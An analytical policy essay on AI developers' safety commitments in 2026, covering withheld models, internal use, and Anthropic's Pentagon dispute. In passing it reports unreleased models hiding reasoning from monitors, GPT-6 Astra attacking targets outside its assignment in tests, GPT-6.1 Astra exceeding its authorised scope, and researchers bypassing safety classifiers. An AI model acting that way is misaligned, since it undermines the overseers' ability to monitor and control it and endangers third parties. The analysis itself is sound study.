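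Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supported state transparency laws but argued that transparency was no longer enough. It also opposed any federal law that would override state rules unless that law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals. In October, however, a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress turned out to override state rules on risk disclosure and incident reporting, according to techtrenches.dev. An Anthropic policy lead then said that the company would change the bill's language on state law. The episode shows that developers can lobby to rewrite the laws that hold them to their promises.

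### Rivals, investors and tied hands

The commitment problem explains much of this record. Under the 2023 policy, a company with a three-month lead whose safeguards took a year to build would have ended up nine months behind a rival that kept going. Anthropic could make that promise in 2023 without knowing whether it would ever face such a choice, but by 2026 it thought the choice likely enough to change the policy. The delays for which Anthropic and OpenAI gave an expected length ran from two weeks to just over six weeks, less than the few months that usually separate the leading companies. A realist would expect such short delays, though the companies may not have needed longer ones. If a developer stayed paused after a rival had overtaken it, that would be much stronger evidence against the realist view.

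Anthropic's temptation to keep expanding has also grown since 2023, so a type shift may have contributed to its February revision. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that the company's revenue rose twelvefold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion. Almost a quarter came from two customers without long-term contracts, who could leave if a competitor had a better model. The stock market listing is less likely to explain the revision, because Anthropic did not file confidentially for it until June. OpenAI also filed in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has signalled that it will not go ahead while safety risks are mounting. If OpenAI stays private, it will avoid one source of pressure to keep expanding.

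Public shareholders cannot easily force Anthropic to train faster. Zvi Mowshowitz explains that its founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, and that a trust with no financial stake elects directors who are to form a majority of the board. Directors must weigh the company's public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. These arrangements let the founders choose restraint but don't require it, and the founders' views may change. Mowshowitz interpreted the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not limit its pace unilaterally, apart from admitting evaluators, and that it would lose to rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. If that is right, a wait much longer than 14 days would conflict with the business plan.

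Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day Amodei publicised the delay, but techtrenches.dev notes that index funds had to buy them at the same time, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged his essay. Amodei argues that restraint can help a company compete. He tells new recruits to let the employers they turned down know which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those employers then take more interest in the practice. Losing such recruits would be one of the audience costs of breaking a pledge.

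Anthropic's cloud computing contracts bind it more firmly than its promise to stop training, and they discourage a pause. It owes about $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, and it cannot cancel most of the agreements. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Leaving all of this capacity idle for six weeks would waste roughly $5 billion to $7 billion, but Anthropic can use the chips to serve customers or improve existing models while it delays a single training run. A year-long pause in all of its AI development would leave it paying for far more computing power than it could readily use.

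## Models that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld from release

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only a small version, because it did not know what people would do with large amounts of machine-written text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after finding little sign of misuse.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI again withheld finished models, this time because of what the models did in tests. Either company could have released its models within days, but the public would have noticed.

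### Four meanings of "not deployed"

When a company says it is holding a model back, it may mean that the public cannot use it at all, that only selected users can, or that anyone can but with some abilities blocked. In the strictest sense, the company's own staff would not use the model either.

Each restriction can fail. Someone may steal a model withheld from the public, a selected user may share access, and a skilled user may bypass the filters that block a capability. Only a ban on internal use prevents a model from helping to build its successor, and neither company has adopted one as a lasting rule.

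### Claude Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, according to a post by Amodei reported in Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it had no plans to release the model publicly. Its security team had found that the model could discover and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to companies that defend important software. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, reports that these companies found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. But an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement, according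 to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

On 9 June Anthropic released an improved model in two versions, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. The public version, Claude Fable 5, uses classifiers (small AI systems that screen requests) to pass risky questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older, weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer of these safeguards, went to selected users.

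Amodei said that by waiting until June Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Four months is an upper limit on the delay, because any developer needs some time to test a new model before selling it. Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons to wait. Mythos was expensive to run, and Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand for its existing products. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* noted that three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped subscribers from using Claude through some outside tools to save capacity. Withholding Mythos also kept competitors from training their own models on its answers (distillation).

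Computing power was still short in June. Anthropic charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for its previous model and planned to remove Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks, until the company had more capacity. Anthropic could probably have rationed Mythos by price in April too, so the shortage doesn't fully explain why it kept that model from the public altogether.

Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. On 11 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which forced Anthropic to suspend both worldwide. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that the government lifted the controls 19 days later. By then Anthropic had built a new classifier, which it said stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

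Anthropic maintained that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos. But the incident showed how much a filtered release depends on its filters. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* noted that Anthropic had judged the unfiltered model too dangerous for the public. If users could easily defeat Fable's safeguards, releasing it would carry much the same risk as releasing the unfiltered model.

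### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has two main ratings. Under the April 2025 version, a model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model rated "Critical" also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, "Critical" means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

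On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Sam Altman presented the new precautions as keeping an old promise, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

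OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full hacking abilities. OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak, which SC Magazine UK compared to Anthropic's Glasswing.

Astra's release would have been harder to justify under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023. OpenAI then said it would deploy only models rated "Medium" or lower after safeguards, and would stop developing any model still rated "Critical" after them. It could have argued that Astra's safeguards lowered its rating enough, but the later rules made that argument unnecessary. A Critical rating now leads OpenAI to limit who can use certain abilities, but doesn't necessarily delay the product.

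OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra, shelving a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI probably gave up some sales. But businesses would also hesitate to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI could still sell them GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old.

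### Anthropic's hold on newer models

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a risk report an internal system, "Model 2", that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. It said it did not plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing its development work in general, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

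Amodei announced a broader hold on 30 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that Anthropic would keep new frontier models from general release until it was better at detecting misuse. Scripps News quoted Amodei as saying that such setbacks had caused "costly delays". Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations three weeks before the announcement, so it had recent products to sell while it waited. Anthropic itself will decide when its misuse detection is good enough.

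| Model | What the company said it would do | What happened outside the company | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Give it only to selected defenders | Selected defenders got it, and so did an unauthorised group | Allowed |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Block some abilities for the public and fewer for selected users | It did so, apart from a 19-day suspension under US export controls | Allowed |
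| Model 2, August | Not release it | No release at the time | Allowed |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Limit full hacking abilities to a few testers | The public got a version that refuses advanced requests | OpenAI paused some work in August |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Release it in October | OpenAI shelved the release | OpenAI paused tool use by its most capable models in September |
| Newer Claude models, November | Withhold them from general release until misuse detection improves | The hold was still in place at the start of December | Anthropic bars capability research for 14 days |

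The companies largely did what they said they would, but they had promised fairly little. Most of their statements described current plans, and none committed the company to withhold a model for a fixed period or until an outside party agreed to its release.

### Why internal use matters

A model that stays inside a company can still increase the company's power. Tech Trenches reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, with around 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. At that rate, four months of work would produce about eight months of progress at the old pace, and AI would account for about 3.2 of the extra four. METR's estimate counts only progress on well-specified tasks and covers all of Anthropic's use of AI, so one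 withheld model would contribute only part of this gain. Still, a company that withholds a model loses sales without necessarily losing its technical lead, because its researchers can use the model to work on the next one.

Rivals have reason to discount a promise not to release a model, because they can't tell from outside whether a developer has put its best model aside or its researchers use it every day. A competitor that assumes the model is in use may speed up its own work. Withholding a model can make the problem of private information worse, since a public release at least shows competitors how strong the leader is.

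Internal use can also harm outsiders directly. Business Today's *Stop training new models* linked unreleased models to several serious incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. The article summarised an Axios investigation, for which Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reported that some unreleased models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to the people monitoring them during testing. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

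OpenAI came closest to banning internal use in September, when its pause also covered tool use by its most capable models. Business Standard reported that OpenAI later said the pause had hurt its competitive position. Anthropic's 14-day wait, which exempts safety research, is much narrower.

Governments have so far concentrated on public releases. An executive order that President Trump signed in June asks companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. On its face, the order doesn't cover a model that a company keeps for its own researchers. Mathur reported that Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases.

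### How quickly others catch up

Withholding a model protects the public only until someone else offers the same abilities with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed competitor, nearly matched Mythos within weeks. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) said that GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos had managed 3 of 10 and that no earlier model had completed the test. Ten attempts each are too few to show which model is better, but GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos on a range of other hacking exercises.

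Anthropic's restraint still had some benefit after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, because OpenAI could filter requests and close the accounts of people who misused the model. The developer of an *open-weight* model, whose files anyone can download, loses most of that control. The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined one such model from the Chinese company Z.ai in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 with hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Open-weight models were therefore about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. AISI also found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks.

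These gaps are the times between public releases, so they exclude the time a developer has a model before releasing it. Anthropic already had Mythos-class models in February, the month it released Opus 4.6. So when Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in June, Z.ai was more than four months behind Anthropic's best internal model.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Z.ai's own unverified figures, reported in CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, the model scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding software flaws, against 83.8 per cent for Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was much weaker at turning flaws into working attacks, completing 130 attack-development tasks in six hours while Mythos 5 completed 247.

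Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks to assess and strengthen the model's safeguards. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The safeguards were still weak. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass them 64 to 100 per cent of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for a competitor of Z.ai, so their results warrant some caution, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

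Anthropic concluded on 29 September that models comparable to Mythos Preview had "now arrived" in the hands of malicious actors. Project Glasswing thus gave defenders roughly five months' head start, depending on when attackers began to use GLM-5.3. That was long enough to find thousands of flaws, though not necessarily to fix them. By Z.ai's figures, someone with GLM-5.3 could build only about half as many attacks in six hours as someone with Mythos 5, so restricting the stronger model still had some value.

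Other estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary. Amodei puts the gap at six to twelve months. Freedom Bunker, a partisan aggregator, reported that a Chinese model published on 4 November came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra, then two months old, on one general index. That small difference doesn't show that the two models are equally dangerous.

A short lead over competitors also makes a promise to withhold a model for a long time harder to believe. If competitors will offer a similar model in five months, a company that withholds its own for a year gives up most of a year's sales but protects the public for only those five months. Others should expect the company to reconsider around the time competitors release their models.

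### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires of itself in a capability area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the other system has changed the risk, and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall danger. It must also announce the reduction publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

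The clause has a reasonable purpose. If anyone can download a model that writes a certain kind of attack, OpenAI protects few people by having its own models refuse, and those refusals may hinder defenders. The requirement to announce the change is also useful, because customers and governments would learn that OpenAI had lowered its standard.

But the clause lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. Suppose ten companies adopt it and one releases a dangerous model with hardly any safeguards. Each of the other nine can argue that relaxing its own rules would add little to the danger, and each need only stay slightly stricter than the worst. If all nine relax their rules, the combined danger could grow considerably, since their models may be cheaper, faster or easier to use than the first one released.

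GLM-5.3 looks like the kind of release OpenAI had in mind when it wrote the clause. But by Z.ai's figures, Mythos 5 built attacks almost twice as fast, so GLM-5.3 would not justify offering the public everything that a model as strong as Mythos 5 can do. OpenAI would have a better case for relaxing its filters on finding flaws, because the two models scored about the same on that task. There is no public record of OpenAI invoking the clause, and its wording may change because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules.

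### Evidence and false claims of restraint

A developer could falsely claim restraint by exaggerating how dangerous a model is, or by citing safety concerns for a delay that had another cause. Outsiders have been much better at checking for exaggeration than at discovering why a company delayed a release.

Most of the early evidence about Mythos came from Anthropic and its partners. Anthropic published a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, but Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute noted that it gave no false-positive rate for the model's hacking tests, so readers could not tell how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, accepted Anthropic's word anyway, because the company had demonstrated numerous bugs and enlisted the world's largest technology firms, so a bluff would soon have failed. AISI then ran its own tests of the model.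 Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits. This evidence makes it very unlikely that Anthropic invented the danger, but it doesn't establish how much a shortage of chips contributed to the decision to withhold the model.

Outsiders can test OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra by asking the public version for help with an attack. AISI tested an early version with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, that version attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI therefore had good reason for its limits, but AISI published these results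 more than three weeks after the release began.

The only public evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra was press reports about internal tests. Outsiders would have seen much the same evidence if OpenAI had shelved a disappointing model and called it dangerous. A government tester with access to the model could have compared its abilities and behaviour with those of GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic's claim about its November hold is the hardest of these to check. Business Standard reported that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm related to a widely used form of encryption, and that independent cryptographers agreed with Anthropic that the algorithm posed no practical threat. This makes it credible that Anthropic has stronger models than it sells, as the Axios investigation also found. But it doesn't show that Anthropic would have released those models by now if its misuse detection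 had been better. They might have been too expensive to run or unfinished.

Evaluators working inside Anthropic could confirm that a model had been ready for release and that safety had caused the delay if the company showed them its launch plans before announcing a hold. However, thezvi reported in December that evaluators inside the labs had not received the full employee-like access that the labs had promised, partly because the labs wanted to protect their intellectual property.

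## Company limits on military and surveillance use

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all promised at some point to keep their AI out of certain military or surveillance work. A company that sells its models depends on its customers to honour these non-deployment pledges, and the customer in this case is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Google and OpenAI dropped most of their limits and took on more defence work. Anthropic refused to drop its last two limits in February 2026, and the government responded by shutting it out of defence contracts.

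### Google's pledge against weapons

Google made its pledge because its employees demanded one. In 2017 it had joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to find people and vehicles in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter asking Google to leave the programme and never build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In June 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue. The list included weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Pichai added that Google would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

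The pledge may have lost Google some business. That October, Google withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But it also lacked some of the certifications the contract required, so it might not have won anyway.

Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it doesn't rule out weapons or surveillance by name. In July, the Pentagon signed an agreement with Google worth up to $200 million.

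Some employees criticised the change on internal message boards, but with much less effect than in 2018. Google had shown it was willing to confront its staff in April 2024, when it fired dozens of employees who had protested against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. The pledge had depended on employees being able to make trouble for the company if it took military work, and by 2025 Google seems to have feared that less.

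### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as activities with a high risk of physical harm. OpenAI rewrote the policies on 10 January and removed "military and warfare", but still barred users from developing weapons or harming people. The Intercept reported the change two days later. OpenAI said it wanted simpler rules and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

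OpenAI then moved closer to combat in stages. In December 2024 it agreed to help Anduril, a defence company, improve its anti-drone systems, and some OpenAI employees objected internally. In June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million for prototypes that could help with both fighting and administration. On 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks.

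OpenAI's published terms let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but prohibit using them to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes that policy itself, and its current directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force without banning autonomous weapons. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and Sam Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the deal in March.

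OpenAI argued that its technical safeguards would protect the limits better than contract wording alone. In an internal memo to Anthropic's staff, Dario Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater". Judge Rita Lin cited the memo in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Amodei was not a neutral critic, since OpenAI was taking over work that Anthropic had just lost.

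### The demand on Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had its own versions, called Claude Gov. The usage policy for these versions allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon knew about both limits when it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

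That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". According to its court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei explained in emails that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons alone. He also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

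On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon wanted. He had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

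On the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic published the policy that withdrew its pledge to pause training. No public evidence connects that decision to its decision to keep the military limits. A long pause in training could have let a rival overtake Anthropic, while keeping the limits put only part of its revenue at risk. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would undermine its founding purpose. Constructivists would expect a promise tied to a company's purpose to last longer than one the company regarded as a policy choice, though Anthropic also had an incentive to impress customers and recruits.

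More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. He formally designated the company on 3 March under two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement, but they did not reach one.

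### The government's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that decisions about war belong to elected leaders and the officials they appoint. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or refuse funding, but neither can remove the head of a software company. The Pentagon therefore insists that once it acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. If every supplier added its own conditions, a commander would have to check those of dozens of companies before planning an operation.

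Officials also worried about what would happen in an emergency. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. An officer facing an incoming swarm of drones may not have time to call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but officials could reasonably wonder what would happen if the company objected to a future one.

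There were some grounds for doubting that Claude would perform. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a partisan account, reported that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), a statement from a think tank close to Trump, Thayer argued that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a technology the armed forces rely on.

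Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in the two uses Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Anthropic could argue that the two clauses would therefore not prevent the Pentagon from doing anything it wanted to do. But someone has to decide what counts as "mass" surveillance or a "fully" autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon did not want to share that decision with a supplier.

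Anthropic's best reply is that limiting the Pentagon to "lawful" use rules out too little. The Pentagon can rewrite its own weapons policy, and American agencies have bought records of people's movements from commercial data brokers without a warrant. An agency could use a model to combine such records and track millions of people without breaking a clear rule. The argument for deferring to elected officials is also weaker for domestic surveillance than for war, because surveillance could help those officials monitor the voters and opponents who are supposed to hold them to account. On weapons, Anthropic mainly argued that Claude was unreliable, but the Pentagon can test that for itself and bears responsibility for the result.

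### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. Judge Lin in California suspended the government's measures on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined on 8 April to suspend the designation made under the other law. The United States was at war with Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against interfering with how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

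Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no reason to think that Anthropic would do so. The government had first claimed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, but it dropped that claim because Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public. She noted that the government no longer defended Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. She did not question the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier.

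The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result by two votes to one on 25 September. The law in that case also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority took this to include a supplier acting openly and with good intentions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply a changed version later. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

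The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

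The two sides have not settled. The day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits Anthropic had insisted on in the negotiations, and it's unclear which terms he meant.

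### How a government can override a limit

A government's mildest response to a company's limits is to buy from another supplier. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, an amount a company of Anthropic's size could afford to lose.

Designation does far more damage because it also affects a company's business with other customers. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures, and one partner switched to a competing model for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement. But at its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $2 billion about every eleven days. A smaller company with the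 same principles might have had to give in.

Trade associations told the court that their members feared treatment similar to Anthropic's. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and a company now deciding whether to set its own limit has to consider the risk of being treated the same way.

The most direct option is to compel the company. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other work. Hegseth threatened to use the act but never did, so no court decided whether it could force Anthropic to supply Claude on terms the company had rejected. It's even less clear that the act could make a company retrain a model to do something the model now refuses to do. Lin thought the threat undermined the designation because it implied that Anthropic was essential to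 national security.

A government can also ignore a limit that the supplier cannot enforce, without using any of these powers. Anthropic's ban on the two uses was purely contractual, and the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Training is a stronger safeguard, because a model that has learned to refuse a task will often refuse it even if the contract allows it. But Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the D.C. Circuit's majority cited this as a reason to fear that the model might fail in a military operation. Technical limits can therefore make a company's promise more believable to the public while giving the government a stronger legal case for excluding the company.

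Competition weakens a single company's refusal further. Suppose four companies could supply a suitable model and each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all four refuse is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, so the government would find a willing supplier about a third of the time. In February 2026 OpenAI announced its deal within hours. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic (docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), but they did so in a personal capacity, and OpenAI kept its contract.

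A company has more influence if its model is hard to replace. Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". CNBC reported that the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. The National Security Agency began using Anthropic's Mythos in April, according to news reports that Lin cited, while the Pentagon was still calling the company a danger. Anthropic's influence may not last, since competitors have usually caught up with its models within months.

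### Image analysis and the limits of inspection

Much military AI is dual use, which makes limits on it hard to check, as Google's work for Project Maven shows. A model that marks every lorry in a drone's video could help a relief agency find people cut off by a flood, an analyst count an enemy convoy, or an officer choose what to bomb. In each case the model receives the same kind of video and returns the same kind of coordinates. If another program then sends the coordinates to a missile without human approval, the whole system is an autonomous weapon, even though the model works the same way as before.

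Anthropic could not have detected this because it cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, and the prompts alone wouldn't reveal what other software did with the answers. Google could claim that its work for Maven was not for offensive use because people reviewed the images, but it had no control over what those people did next.

The Pentagon can see much more, but it may still be unsure whether it has broken the limit. Suppose an officer has to approve a target every 20 seconds. A human made each decision, so the Pentagon could say that the weapon isn't fully autonomous. Anthropic could reply that nobody can judge a target properly that quickly. Unless the contract specifies how much time or information the officer must have, both readings are reasonable.

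Surveillance raises the same difficulty. A model that searches video of a foreign port for one suspect also scans the faces of any American tourists there, and it can't tell their nationality from the video. Amodei warned the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. An analyst could therefore breach the limit by accident. An analyst could also stay within the limit while building a system that someone else could later use to monitor an American city.

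An independent inspector could settle some of these questions by comparing the model's records with those of the weapons and databases connected to it. But the inspector would also learn how American forces find and choose targets, and governments have refused arms inspections to protect that kind of secret.

### What an adversary can infer

A foreign government would learn very little from Anthropic's terms about what American forces will do. The surveillance limit protects only Americans, and the policy expressly allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic justifies the weapons limit mainly by Claude's current unreliability, so it could lift the limit for a more reliable model without contradicting itself. Neither limit applies to other companies' models, and an adversary cannot know which model a particular weapon uses.

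The Pentagon put great effort into removing two clauses that it said it had no wish to breach, but an adversary cannot tell from this whether it plans to build fully autonomous weapons. A government with such plans would have rejected the clauses, and so would one that merely refused to let suppliers set conditions. A cautious adversary will therefore prepare for the weapons.

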